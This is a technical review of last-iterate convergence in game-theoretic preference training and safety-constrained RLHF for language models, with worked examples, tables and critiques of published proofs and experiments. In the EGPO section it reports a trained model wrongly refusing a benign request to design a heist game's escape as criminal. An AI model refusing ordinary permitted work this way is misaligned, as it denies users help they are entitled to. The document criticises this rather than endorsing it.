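Part of this dependence on the game is unavoidable. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the weight an algorithm gives old payoffs. In optimistic multiplicative weights, the log-odds between two actions depend on the total difference in their payoffs since training began. An action that did badly for 500 steps may need hundreds of good steps to recover, even if it is now the best reply.

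Their hard games have two actions per player and losses to the first player of

| | Second player's action 1 | Second player's action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First player's action 1 | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| First player's action 2 | 0 | 1 |

At the only equilibrium, the first player plays action 2 with probability δ/(1 + δ). For small δ, the duality gap can still be large after 1/δ steps, so no single rate holds for all these games.

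These games aren't symmetric, so they aren't preference games, but they can be converted into preference games with four responses. Each response stands for a pair of actions, one for each role, and the margin by which one response beats another is half the first response's total payoff from playing both roles against the second. Each response's payoff is then a sum of two terms, one per role, so optimistic self-play from a uniform start reproduces the two players' learning exactly, up to a factor of two in the step size. Its duality gap equals theirs at every step, so the lower bound applies in full.

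With δ = 0.01, the conversion gives these preference probabilities:

| | against G | against H | against J | against K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 50% | 50.5% | 24.5% | 25% |
| H | 49.5% | 50% | 74.5% | 75% |
| J | 75.5% | 25.5% | 50% | 0% |
| K | 75% | 25% | 100% | 50% |

In a rough calculation with a step size of 1, the policy answers H roughly 90% of the time within about 30 steps. Only G beats H, and only narrowly, so the gap is below 0.01. G then slowly gains on H while the probabilities of J and K keep shrinking, eventually to around e^(−60). After about 500 steps, G overtakes H. J and K beat G about 75% of the time, but they are now so rare that the policy keeps moving towards G. At around step 950, it answers G about 90% of the time, and its gap has risen to about 0.4.

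A developer who measured the exact gap at step 300 would conclude that training had converged. The KL divergence from the equilibrium would have revealed the problem, but computing it requires knowing the equilibrium. For smaller δ, the failure comes later and is just as large.

Cai and colleagues prove the same lower bound for several related algorithms, including one that combines total past payoffs with a squared Euclidean penalty. The bound does not apply to optimistic gradient ascent, although it uses the same Euclidean geometry. Optimistic gradient ascent stops lowering an action's probability at zero and discards any further disadvantage, so the probability can rise again as soon as the action does well. The algorithm's last-iterate gap falls as 1/√T, with a constant that depends only on the number of actions and the size of the payoffs. However, each step has to project the probabilities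 back onto the simplex, which the EGPO paper calls intractable for neural networks.

A KL penalty is another way to discount old payoffs. In EGPO and Nash Mirror Prox, each step multiplies the contribution of all earlier payoffs by 1 − ηβ. At the largest step size Tiapkin and colleagues allow, that contribution halves about every 4 steps when β = 0.1 and every 35 steps when β = 0.01. This helps explain how their theorem can give one convergence rate for all preference games, while no such rate exists for unpenalised optimistic multiplicative weights.

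### Guarantees compared

The table covers the main training algorithms discussed so far that have a convergence proof. The results assume exact updates of a tabular policy, with n possible responses and T steps. Explicit rates for the regularised equilibrium are in KL divergence. For the original equilibrium, linear rates are in KL divergence and other explicit rates are in duality gap.

| Algorithm | Target | Iterate | Rate | Main condition |
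|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or IPO on fixed data | Minimiser of the training loss | Last | Linear | Data connect all responses; for DPO, through chains of wins in both directions |
| SPO, SPPO | Original equilibrium | Average | 1/√T | Step size of order 1/√T |
| Direct Nash Optimization | Original equilibrium | Average | Depends on regression error | Accurate regression in every round |
| Plain multiplicative weights | Original equilibrium | Last | Linear | One response beats all others; small steps |
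| Online IPO | Regularised equilibrium | Last | Linear | Exact gradients and a strong enough penalty |
| Magnetic mirror descent | Regularised equilibrium | Last | (1 + ηβ)^(−T) | η ≤ β/L² |
| Nash-MD, INPO | Regularised equilibrium | Last | 1/(β²T) | Shrinking step sizes |
| Repeated full penalised replies | Regularised equilibrium | Last | Linear | Nearly additive preferences, relative to the penalty |
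| EGPO | Regularised equilibrium | Last | (1 − ηβ)^T | η ≤ 1/(β + 2n + 1) in its own proof |
| Nash Mirror Prox | Regularised equilibrium | Last | (1 + 2β)^(−T) | β ≤ 1/2 |
| EGPO or Nash Mirror Prox with a small penalty | Original equilibrium | Last | About 1/T; EGPO's bound adds a factor of n | Uniform reference policy; accuracy chosen in advance |
| MPO, COMAL | Original equilibrium | Last | None proved with a KL penalty | Exact solution of every round; for COMAL, full support |
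| ONPO/OMWU | Original equilibrium | Average | 1/T | Constant step size of at most 1/2 |
| ONPO/OMWU | Original equilibrium | Last | Linear, with constants that depend on the game | Unique equilibrium or full support |
| Optimistic gradient ascent | Original equilibrium | Last | 1/√T | Projection onto the simplex at every step |
| Playing the running average | Original equilibrium | Last | log(n)/T | A single policy that represents the average |

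## Training under safety constraints

When developers make a model as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit, training can circle its target even if people's preferences contain no cycles. The usual method penalises harm and adjusts the penalty during training, so the model and the penalty act like opponents in a game.

### The harm limit as a game

Safe RLHF, a framework that Dai and colleagues published in 2024, learns separate scores for helpfulness and harm from comparisons. The policy should then maximise the usual RLHF objective while its average harm stays at or below a limit d. With r(y) as the helpfulness score and h(y) as the harm score, the Lagrangian combines the two requirements:

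L(p, λ) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(p ‖ μ) − λ · (E[h(y)] − d)

One player picks the policy p to maximise L. The other picks the penalty weight λ, which can't be negative, to minimise L. If average harm exceeds d, the second player can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ, so the first player has to pick a policy that meets the limit. If average harm is below d, the best λ is zero. An equilibrium of this game is called a saddle point. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of breaking the limit.

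The limit applies to harm averaged over prompts and responses. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) calls this a relaxation of the original aim of keeping the harm from the model's outputs within a threshold. A policy could meet a 10% limit while always answering the same tenth of prompts harmfully.

### Circling the limit

Take one prompt with two answers. The harmful answer earns a reward of 1 and the safe answer 0, and harmful answers may make up at most 10% of responses. Let a be the probability of the harmful answer, and leave out the KL penalty for now:

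L = a − λ(a − 0.1)

The saddle point is at a harm rate of a = 0.1 and a weight of λ = 1. When λ = 1, the penalty cancels the reward, so the policy gains nothing by changing a. When a = 0.1, the last term is zero for any λ.

Primal-dual training updates the policy and the weight together. With a step size of η, plain gradient steps are

a′ = a + η(1 − λ)

λ′ = λ + η(a − 0.1)

Starting from a harm rate of 15% with η = 0.1, one loop looks like this:

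| Step | Harmful answers | Penalty weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% | 1.000 |
| 16 | 9.9% | 1.054 |
| 32 | 4.1% | 0.997 |
| 47 | 9.8% | 0.937 |
| 63 | 16.8% | 1.000 |

At step 0 the policy breaks the safety limit, so the weight rises. By step 32 the policy is too cautious, and the weight is falling. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the saddle point by 1 + η², so the loops around that point grow. In the third loop, the policy stops giving the harmful answer for a while.

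The average policy still meets the limit. Adding up the weight updates over T steps gives

average harm rate − 0.1 = (λ_T − λ₀)/(ηT)

as long as the weight never reaches zero. If it does, the average harm rate can only be lower than this. The excess therefore vanishes as T grows, provided that the weight stays bounded. Over the 63 steps in the table, the average harm rate is 10.0%, although single checkpoints range from about 4% to 17%.

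*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes oscillation near the constraint limit as common. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, show it for a standard primal-dual method on a problem with only two actions. They also object to deploying a mixture of checkpoints, because the mixture meets the limit only in expectation over the random choice of checkpoint.

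This objection is serious if the developer draws one checkpoint and uses it for every prompt, since that checkpoint may give harmful answers 17% of the time. If the developer draws a new checkpoint for each prompt, users as a whole receive harmful answers 10% of the time.

### The optimistic primal-dual method

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, add a look-ahead to both players' updates, which damps the rotation as it does in the preference game. Their method allows several limits at once. With one limit, each step has four parts:

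1. Compute a trial policy from the current policy, using the previous trial weight.
2. Compute a trial weight from the current weight, using the previous trial policy's harm.
3. Update the current policy, using the new trial weight.
4. Update the current weight, using the new trial policy's harm.

Both policy updates maximise the Lagrangian minus a penalty of 1/η times the KL divergence from the current policy. For a tabular policy, the third part is

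log p′(y) = [log p(y) + ηβ log μ(y) + η(r(y) − λ h(y))]/(1 + ηβ) + constant

where λ is the trial weight. The weight updates are gradient steps that stop at zero.

Their main theorem gives linear last-iterate convergence to the saddle point, assuming that scores are bounded, that the reference policy gives every response positive probability, and that some policy stays strictly within every limit. The error is the KL divergence of the policy from its target plus the squared error in the weights. With one limit, scores between −1 and 1, and β = 0.1, the stated rate reduces this error by at least 3.2% per step, or a hundredfold in about 140 steps.

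The printed proof doesn't establish this, because one of its inequalities can fail. The inequality requires the weight to move a long way in any step that starts and ends far from the target. With the proof's constants, the squared movement must be at least 36% of the squared distance from the target, even in a step that leaves the weight where it started. But if the trial policies meet the limit exactly, the weight doesn't move at all, however far it is from the target.

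The stated rate can't hold in general either. Suppose the limit in the two-answer example is 0.1% instead of 10%, and the reference policy has the same harm rate. Harmful answers are then so rare that an error in the weight barely changes the harm rate, so the weight receives only a weak correction. In a linear approximation with the theorem's step sizes, the error eventually shrinks by less than 1% per step. The method still converges in this example, but several times more slowly than the theorem states.

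For policies with shared parameters, Li and colleagues claim convergence only to a neighbourhood of the saddle point, whose size depends on the error in each parameter update and on p_min, the smallest probability that any policy gives to a response. Even if p_min is 0.05 and the policy's log-probabilities change no faster than its parameters, a residual of 0.01 requires an update error below 10⁻¹¹, and p_min is far smaller for text. The proof uses the same faulty inequality and also treats the set of available policies as convex, although a mixture of two networks' policies is generally not the policy of any single network.

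### When plain updates are enough

Li and colleagues argue that plain primal-dual updates may fail to converge even with a KL penalty. They demonstrate this on a version of the two-answer example in which the limit is 30%, the reference policy also gives the harmful answer 30% of the time, and β = 0.05. With step sizes of 0.6 for both players, the optimistic method converges but plain updates don't.

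Whether plain training converges in this example depends on the step size. The KL penalty pulls the policy inwards, as it does in the preference game, and in a linear approximation near the saddle point, plain simultaneous updates converge at any step size below about 0.24. At 0.6, plain updates also converge if the weight update uses the new policy instead of the old one, which is the order in Li and colleagues' general framework earlier in the paper. The example therefore shows that the optimistic method tolerates larger steps, which is useful, but it does not show a fundamental failure of plain training.

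The language-model experiment has a similar limitation, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes that made the plain method unstable. They started from a 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, used the reward and harm models released with Safe RLHF, and trained on about 27,000 prompts. The optimistic version met the safety limit with competitive rewards, while the plain version became less safe. The optimistic version also scored better on both helpfulness and safety in the final evaluation, which used learned scoring models instead of human raters. A fair comparison would also tune the plain version's step sizes.

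The experimental algorithm looks ahead only when it updates the weight. If g_t is the current gradient for the weight, the algorithm applies the update 2g_t − g_{t−1} to log λ. Over the run, these updates add up to the sum of all gradients so far plus the latest one again, which engineers call proportional-integral control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel had already used proportional and derivative terms in 2020 to reduce oscillation in penalty weights. The experiment is better evidence for this older idea than for the two-sided method in the theorem.

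### Results from constrained reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers had studied the same problem for policies that make a sequence of decisions. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives two methods that update the policy and the weight together and have last-iterate guarantees.

Ding and colleagues' regularised method adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic penalty on the weight, both of strength τ. These terms damp the rotation but move the saddle point. In the two-answer example with a 10% limit and τ = 0.01, the policy at the new saddle point has a harm rate of about 11%. More training won't remove this excess, but training with a limit just under 9% would bring the final harm rate to 10%. Ding and colleagues note that such a margin can ensure that the last policy doesn't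 violate the original limit.

Their optimistic method converges linearly to an exact saddle point. Lu and colleagues caution that its rate depends on constants that may be unbounded. They also improve on the regularised method and remove an assumption that training can start from every possible state. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds for policies stored as a table compare as follows:

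| Method | Policy-gradient evaluations for error ε | For ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε⁶ | 10¹² |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step per weight update | 1/ε⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| The same, after solving accurately for the first policy | 1/ε^3.5 | 10⁷ |
| Lu and colleagues, accurate policy solution for every weight | 1/ε² | 10⁴ |

Taking two policy steps per weight update instead of one lowers the third figure to about 320,000. Even a little nested optimisation therefore greatly improves these bounds.

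A last-iterate guarantee doesn't cover the earlier policies produced during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that earlier work on safe RLHF doesn't explicitly guarantee the safety of individual iterates during training. This matters if people use the model, or if it can take actions, before training ends.

### Solving for the penalty weight first

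Another way to avoid the oscillation is to find the right weight before training the policy, but this requires a KL penalty. Without one, a weight of 1 in the two-answer example makes the answers equally good, so always giving the harmful answer is as good a solution as the policy that meets the limit. Even the optimal weight may therefore not be enough to identify the right policy, a problem Ding and colleagues call the scalarisation fallacy.

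The KL penalty removes the tie because it gives each weight a single best policy. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use this to split training into two stages. They first minimise the dual function, which is the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach at a given weight. For one prompt it is

D(λ) = β log E_μ[exp((r(y) − λ h(y))/β)] + λd

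where E_μ averages over the reference policy's responses. This is a convex function of λ, and its slope is the limit minus the harm rate of the best policy at that weight. The second stage is ordinary alignment training with the fixed score r(y) − λ h(y), so the policy no longer faces a changing opponent.

Suppose that the reference policy gives the harmful answer half of the time, β = 0.1, and the limit on the harm rate is 10%. The right weight is then about 1.22. If the first stage's weight is off by 0.1, the best policy for that weight has a harm rate of about 23% if the weight is too low, or 4% if it is too high. With β = 0.01, an error of 0.01 has the same effect.

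Estimating the dual function can be difficult when β is small. At β = 0.1 and a fixed weight, a safe response with a reward of 1 counts about 22,000 times as much in the estimate as one with a reward of 0. A modest sample from the reference policy may easily miss a rare response that would change the estimate substantially.

The second stage can also fail to meet the limit because a neural network may not reach the best policy, as Li and colleagues point out. If training moves the log-odds only halfway from the reference policy to the target, the harm rate in this example is 25%. Primal-dual training would then raise the weight, whereas the two-stage method keeps it fixed. A developer could measure the harm rate after training, adjust the weight and train again, but this requires another training run. Li and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Botong Zhang and colleagues that alternates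 between training the policy and updating the weight.

Huang and colleagues leave imperfect reward and safety models to future work, and they had not yet tested several limits at once. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) later used a similar one-dimensional dual problem for alignment at inference time. For a single harm limit and a stable reference policy, finding the weight first seems simpler than damping an oscillation, provided that someone then measures the deployed model's harm rate.

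## From exact updates to trained language models

Most convergence theorems for preference games describe a learner that keeps a table of probabilities and knows every payoff exactly. Language-model training differs from this in several ways:

| The proofs assume | Language-model experiments use |
|---|---|
| A separate parameter for each prompt and response | One network, in which each update affects many responses |
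| Exact payoffs under people's preferences | Sampled comparisons, usually judged by another model |
| A complete solution to each inner problem | A few gradient steps, such as four per update in MPO |
| Updates to all responses, or uniformly sampled pairs | Pairs from the current policy or something close to it |
| Enough steps for the bound to become small | Often three or four rounds |

Existing theorems relax only one or two of these assumptions at a time, so experiments are needed to determine how well the algorithms work on real models.

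### Noisy payoffs

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* extends its theorem to payoffs with random errors. The errors must average zero and be independent across responses, and a constant σ² limits their size. With n possible responses, the expected KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium p_β after T steps is at most

(1 − ηβ)^T · KL(p_β ‖ p₀) + 4σ² log(3n)/β

The first term is the bound for exact payoffs. The second doesn't shrink, however long training runs.

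If a developer estimates each payoff from k yes-or-no comparisons, σ² is 1/(4k) and the second term is log(3n)/(kβ). With three responses, β = 0.1 and one comparison per payoff, the second term is about 22. A policy that starts at the reference policy has a divergence of at most 5, so the bound is uninformative. Reducing the second term to 0.01 would take about 2,200 comparisons per response in each half of every step.

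The algorithm should do much better than this bound suggests. Each step keeps a fraction 1 − ηβ of the old log-probabilities, so errors from roughly 1/(ηβ) steps partly cancel. In a linear approximation near the equilibrium of the three-response cycle with a uniform reference policy, the remaining divergence is about ησ²/(6β). With one comparison per payoff, this equals 0.06 at the theorem's largest step size of 0.14, and 0.004 at a step size of 0.01. But smaller steps take longer. At 0.01, reducing the first term a hundredfold takes about 4,600 steps.

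This averaging only helps with errors that cancel. If the judge consistently overrates long answers, more comparisons bring the policy closer to the equilibrium of a game defined by the judge's biased preferences.

Zhang's last-iterate bound on the duality gap for sampled payoffs has no term that stays constant during training. With ten candidate responses and a constant of one, the bound falls to 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100,000. But Zhang's algorithm is hard to use with a language model, as are other algorithms that play a running average.

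### Which responses training samples

EGPO's implementation takes gradient steps on an online form of the IPO loss. These steps match the algorithm in the theorem only if the pairs in the loss are sampled uniformly from all possible responses. If they are sampled from the current policy, the expected gradient for each response is proportional to its probability, so rare responses get very small updates. In simulations with exact tabular updates, this version failed to converge linearly.

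Uniform sampling is impossible for text, so the EGPO paper approximates it by sampling each token from the ten most likely ones at temperature 2. This temperature takes the square root of the odds between tokens, so odds of 81 to 1 become 9 to 1. The responses are more varied, but the sampling is still far from uniform and never produces a token outside the top ten.

A training run can therefore converge without sampling a much better response. Nan and colleagues describe this coverage problem for online DPO, and Barla and colleagues describe it for DPO on stored data.

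### Simulated games

Simulations avoid most of these difficulties and allow exact measurements. The EGPO paper uses random games with 10 responses for tabular policies and 100 for a small neural network. With exact tabular updates, EGPO's duality gap in the regularised game falls along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as the theorem predicts. Its advantage over the other methods is largest when the penalty β is 0.01. At larger penalties, plain self-play on the penalised game does about as well.

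That last result is less surprising than the paper suggests. The paper attributes only an average-iterate guarantee to plain self-play, but Sokota and colleagues' theorem guarantees linear last-iterate convergence for step sizes within a certain limit, and all the step sizes in these tabular simulations are within it.

Chen and colleagues ran similar simulations to compare optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU) with five other algorithms, using β = 0.001 for those with a penalty. OMWU's duality gap in the original game shrank at a linear rate in every tabular game, while the penalised methods levelled off at a value that depended on β. OMWU also did best with a neural network. Most of these games were constructed to have a full-support equilibrium, which the OMWU theorem requires. The rest almost certainly had a unique equilibrium, so the older theorem by Wei and colleagues covers them.

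The three methods with nested optimisation (SPPO, MPO and ONPO) failed to converge, even after an extensive search for good settings. Chen and colleagues suggest that ten inner steps may have been too few. More steps would have lengthened run times that were already 3 to 10 times those of the other methods.

ONPO's failure is the most informative of the three, because ONPO and OMWU are the same algorithm when updates are exact. The OMWU implementation converged and the ONPO one didn't, which suggests that errors in solving the inner problems can prevent the last-iterate convergence that exact updates guarantee. SPPO's failure is weaker evidence, since even its exact updates can circle the equilibrium. MPO's inner problem was particularly hard. At β = 0.001, the bound for magnetic mirror descent guarantees a hundredfold reduction in a single round's error only after more than a million steps.

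Chen and colleagues also plotted the last and average iterates of penalised self-play, which differed sharply. They present this as an argument for last-iterate guarantees. The difference shows that the choice of iterate can matter in a small game, but they lacked the computing resources to test OMWU on a language model.

Two other simulations agree with the theory. Liu and colleagues compared COMAL with a wide range of algorithms on a game with three responses, and only COMAL's last iterate converged to the equilibrium of the original game. Wang and colleagues measured duality gaps and found that standard deep reinforcement learning methods had poor last-iterate convergence even in Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker.

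### MPO on Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B

The main language-model experiment by Wang and colleagues tested whether MPO makes a model safer. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, on example answers, and then ran three rounds of self-play on prompts from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-Harmless. A preference model of similar size judged the comparisons. They evaluated the results with a separate model that scores harm, where lower is safer, and with GPT-4o, which compared each model's answers with the starting model's:

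| | Harm, PKU-SafeRLHF | Harm, HH-Harmless | Wins (GPT-4o) | Losses (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | | |
| Round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8% | 21.7% |
| Round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9% | 10.8% |
| Round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5% | 9.6% |
| Without self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1% | 15.7% |

The rest of GPT-4o's comparisons were ties. All its percentages match fractions of 83, so there were probably 83 questions, and the improvement from round 2 to round 3 is about eight questions.

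The gains are large, and they are more convincing because neither evaluator was the judge used in training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the harm score fell by 10.1, then 5.2, then 2.4 in successive rounds. Convergence would produce shrinking changes like these, but they could also mean that the harm score becomes less sensitive as answers become very safe, and three rounds are too few to tell which explanation is right.

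The run without self-play used as many prompts as the three rounds combined, but the resulting model was only about as safe as the model after round 1. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model trained against a fixed opponent overfits to that opponent, and that self-play is necessary.

Another possible explanation is that the self-play model became safer simply because it was free to move further from its starting point. MPO replaces the opponent and the reference policy at the same time, so omitting self-play presumably left the original reference policy in place too. With the experiment's penalty of 0.2, exact training of a tabular policy can change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of e⁵, about 150, in one round. Replacing the reference policy each round raises that limit to e¹⁵, about 3.3 million, over three rounds.

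The same problem affects their ablation study, which kept the reference policy fixed throughout training. This version did significantly worse in their chart, and they take this as confirmation that it converges only to the regularised equilibrium. But a fixed reference policy with a strong penalty would score worse on safety whether or not it had converged. Comparing MPO with a version that has a fixed reference policy and a much weaker penalty would separate the two explanations.

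Nor do these results test MPO's last-iterate theorem, which doesn't cover the frozen-opponent version used for language models.

The quality of the preference model used as the judge also limits what an equilibrium would mean here. On RewardBench, which tests how often a model picks the better of two responses, the Gemma-2B preference model scored 81.4% on safety but only 42.3% on difficult chat comparisons, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

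The second experiment used Llama-3-8B, a better preference model, and 30,000 general prompts over four rounds. The average score on Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a set of six benchmarks, rose from 33.16 to 33.95, with three-quarters of the gain in the first round. The score on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, rose the most, from 48.54 to 51.38, while the score on MUSR, another reasoning benchmark, fell from 42.32 to 40.87. These changes are small, and the benchmarks are a poor test of whether a model can balance conflicting preferences because they mostly test whether it can find a correct answer.

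### EGPO on Gemma-2-2B

The EGPO paper directly compares several algorithms in an experiment. All started from the same Gemma-2-2B model, which also served as the reference policy, and trained for ten epochs, or passes, on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with β = 0.1. Another Gemma-2-2B model, fine-tuned on preference data, served as the judge. The paper treats this judge's preferences as the true ones, so the comparison does not depend on whether they match people's preferences.

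For each algorithm, the paper compares every epoch's checkpoint with the reference policy, selects the best two, and then compares the selected checkpoints directly:

| Method | Best win rate over reference (epoch) | Win rate after epoch 10 | EGPO's win rate against its best two |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77.4% (8) | 75.2% | |
| Nash-MD | 72.9% (10) | 72.9% | 53–56% |
| Plain penalised self-play | 72.8% (6) | 70.7% | 56–58% |
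| MPO | 71.9% (7) | 66.3% | 51–53% |
| Online IPO, pairs from the policy | 66.8% (6) | 65.2% | 65–66% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 55.2% (4) | 53.1% | 74% |

Nash-MD-PG is Munos and colleagues' original policy-gradient implementation of Nash-MD.

Selecting the best checkpoints is odd for an algorithm whose main claimed advantage is its last iterate, and it affects the comparison. Measured by wins against the reference policy, EGPO leads Nash-MD by 4.5 points with the best checkpoints but by only 2.3 points after epoch 10. Its lead over MPO grows from 5.5 to 8.9 points because MPO deteriorates after its peak. MPO also stays between 57% and 59% for the first six epochs and then jumps to 71.9%. A change of reference policy may have caused the jump, but a run this uneven is a weak basis for ranking MPO.

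The margins over MPO in the direct comparison are too small to establish a winner. Each win rate comes from ten responses to each of 100 prompts. Even if all 1,000 comparisons were independent, the standard error could be as high as 1.6 points, and responses to the same prompt are likely to be correlated.

Plain self-play is the most useful baseline because it samples responses as EGPO does and mainly lacks only the look-ahead step. EGPO clearly beats it, but the lead was already 7 points after the first epoch (62.5% to 55.5%). With small steps the two updates are nearly identical, and self-play has had little time to cycle after one epoch, so I doubt that EGPO leads because it damps these cycles. Its extra computation per step may explain part of the lead.

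Sampling seems to matter at least as much as the look-ahead. Plain self-play and the online IPO baseline have the same target, but self-play draws varied pairs at temperature 2, while online IPO draws ordinary samples from the policy. Self-play wins 58–59% of their direct comparisons. The paper attributes Nash-MD's much larger advantage over Nash-MD-PG to avoiding nested optimisation, but those two methods also sample at different temperatures.

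The selected checkpoints fit a single ranking, which from best to worst is EGPO, MPO, Nash-MD, plain self-play, online IPO, Nash-MD-PG and the reference policy. Each model won more than half of its comparisons with every model ranked below it. The paper describes the judge's preferences as non-transitive because MPO beats Nash-MD directly but has a lower win rate against the reference policy. This isn't a cycle, since MPO beats both. Cycles may still exist among the responses to individual prompts, but these results don't show that they affected training.

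A higher win rate under this judge doesn't always mean a better answer, either. One test prompt asks how to design the escape in a game about robbing a shop. The model trained with EGPO wrongly replied that designing such a game would be a crime and recommended a puzzle game instead. The paper presents its sample answers as examples of identifying harm and offering a safe alternative.

### COMAL and other language-model tests

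Liu and colleagues ran longer experiments and compared both the best and the last checkpoints, which is a better test of a last-iterate method. They trained Qwen2-1.5B on UltraFeedback for up to 42 iterations. COMAL won more than half of its comparisons with DPO, iterative IPO and INPO, but beating a few other methods is a much weaker property than being an equilibrium of the original game.

The experiments with the other algorithms provide less evidence about convergence. INPO's lasted three rounds, and the ONPO paper notes that about three iterations are typical in preference training. Any advantage over other methods after so few rounds reflects early progress, whereas the theorems concern behaviour after many steps. Tiapkin and colleagues report competitive results for a language-model version of Nash Mirror Prox, but it has to approximate each half-step with a limited number of gradient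 updates.

These experiments are hard to combine into one ranking because they use different models, prompts and judges. Researchers also mostly test their own methods. COMAL beats INPO in the COMAL paper, EGPO beats MPO in the EGPO paper, and OMWU beats EGPO in simulations by a team that includes all three of EGPO's developers. The results may still be right, but developers usually know how to tune their own method better than someone else's. An independent comparison with equal computation and tuning would be more informative than another win over a baseline.

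### Exploitability and average policies

No published language-model experiment on these algorithms appears to measure the duality gap, the quantity that many of the theorems bound. Wang and colleagues report it for Kuhn poker, and the EGPO paper and Chen and colleagues report it for simulated games. The gap cannot be computed exactly for a language model, but any opponent that beats the model more than half the time gives a lower bound on it.

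EGPO's tournament already provides some of these bounds. An EGPO checkpoint beat the final Nash-MD checkpoint in 55.4% of comparisons, so the Nash-MD checkpoint's duality gap under the judge's preferences is at least about 0.11. For the best checkpoint of plain self-play, the lower bound is about 0.15. No other algorithm's selected checkpoint won more than 47.9% of comparisons against EGPO's best one, which is encouraging, but none of those opponents had been trained specifically to beat it. A stronger test would freeze the final model and train a new opponent against it. This would take about one extra run, since it is ordinary preference training with a fixed opponent.

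The same experiment allows a rough comparison of last and average policies, although the paper doesn't make one. If a developer picks one of the ten checkpoints at random for each prompt, the mixture's win rate over the reference policy is simply the mean of the ten win rates:

| Method | Last checkpoint | Mixture of all ten | Mixture of the last five |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
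| Nash-MD | 72.9% | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| Plain penalised self-play | 70.7% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| MPO | 66.3% | 62.5% | 66.9% |
| Online IPO, pairs from the policy | 65.2% | 63.5% | 65.6% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 53.1% | 53.9% | 54.2% |

The mixture of all ten checkpoints is usually worse than the last checkpoint, because it includes weak models from early in training. Without the first five, the mixture does slightly better than the last checkpoint for every method except Nash-MD, but the differences are all about one point or less and could easily be noise. By this measure, deploying a mixture of late checkpoints instead of the last one makes almost no difference.

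A win rate over one fixed opponent can't show whether the mixture or the last checkpoint is harder to exploit, though. If late checkpoints have different weaknesses, a mixture could be much harder to beat than any one of them while having the same win rate over the reference policy. Testing this would require evaluating the mixture and the last checkpoint against the same strong opponents. The 60 checkpoints from EGPO's experiment would be enough for a first attempt, with no further training.

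## What convergence says about alignment

Last-iterate convergence saves storage and may also make alignment training more reliable. Cai and colleagues argue in their survey that if the last iterate converges, the final model inherits the stability of the equilibrium, so its alignment is the limit of the learning process and more than an empirical observation. They also describe a small duality gap as "a formal certificate of approximate alignment".

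This argument has four premises:

1. Developers evaluate and deploy the final model.
2. An equilibrium of the preference game is a good target.
3. The preference function in training reflects what people want.
4. Training meets the conditions of the convergence theorem.

### Stopping times and audits

Developers normally deploy one model from late in training, although they could serve a mixture of checkpoints instead. If training circles the equilibrium, the deployed model's behaviour depends on when training stops. In the three-response cycle with very small steps, if the policy starts by answering A half of the time and splits the rest evenly, each response's probability swings between 19% and 50%. If C is an answer a safety team would object to, the model gives it 25% of the time at the start and 50% of the time a third of a loop later, which is roughly 90 steps at a step size of 0.1.

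Auditors who sampled 1,000 responses at the start would estimate the rate of C to within about three percentage points. Their estimate would be 25 points too low for the later checkpoint, and a larger sample wouldn't correct this.

A developer who audits the exact model that users will get doesn't have this problem, because a frozen model no longer changes. But testing takes time, and developers may keep training in the meantime or release an updated version later. A last-iterate guarantee would let them apply some of the earlier results to the newer model. If two checkpoints are both within a KL divergence of ε from the same equilibrium, Pinsker's inequality implies that their rates of any kind of response, including harmful ones, differ by at most √(2ε).

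With ε = 0.01, that is still 14 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points, which a team might want when measuring a rare harm, requires a divergence of 0.0000005. For exact updates with β = 0.1, the bound for Nash Mirror Prox reaches this level after 89 steps, and the bound for Nash-MD after 1.6 billion. A linear rate is therefore much more useful for auditing than a 1/T rate.

It is unclear how often language models circle in this way. Most experiments report win rates against fixed opponents, which can hide the circling. In the three-response cycle, every policy wins exactly half of its comparisons with the uniform policy, so a developer who used the uniform policy as the benchmark would see no change. Stopping time also matters for methods that can't cycle, such as DPO, because the model's quality can peak before training ends.

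### Majorities and minorities

The case for the original equilibrium is that no policy beats it. Voting theorists call the same rule maximal lotteries and apply further tests. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response. If there is none, they look at the Smith set, the smallest non-empty group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. A method is Smith consistent if its solution uses only responses from the Smith set.

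Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, work out which games pass this test. They replace each preference probability t with a payoff Ψ(t), and assume that there are no ties and that Ψ is continuous at one half. The game is then Smith consistent exactly when

Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t

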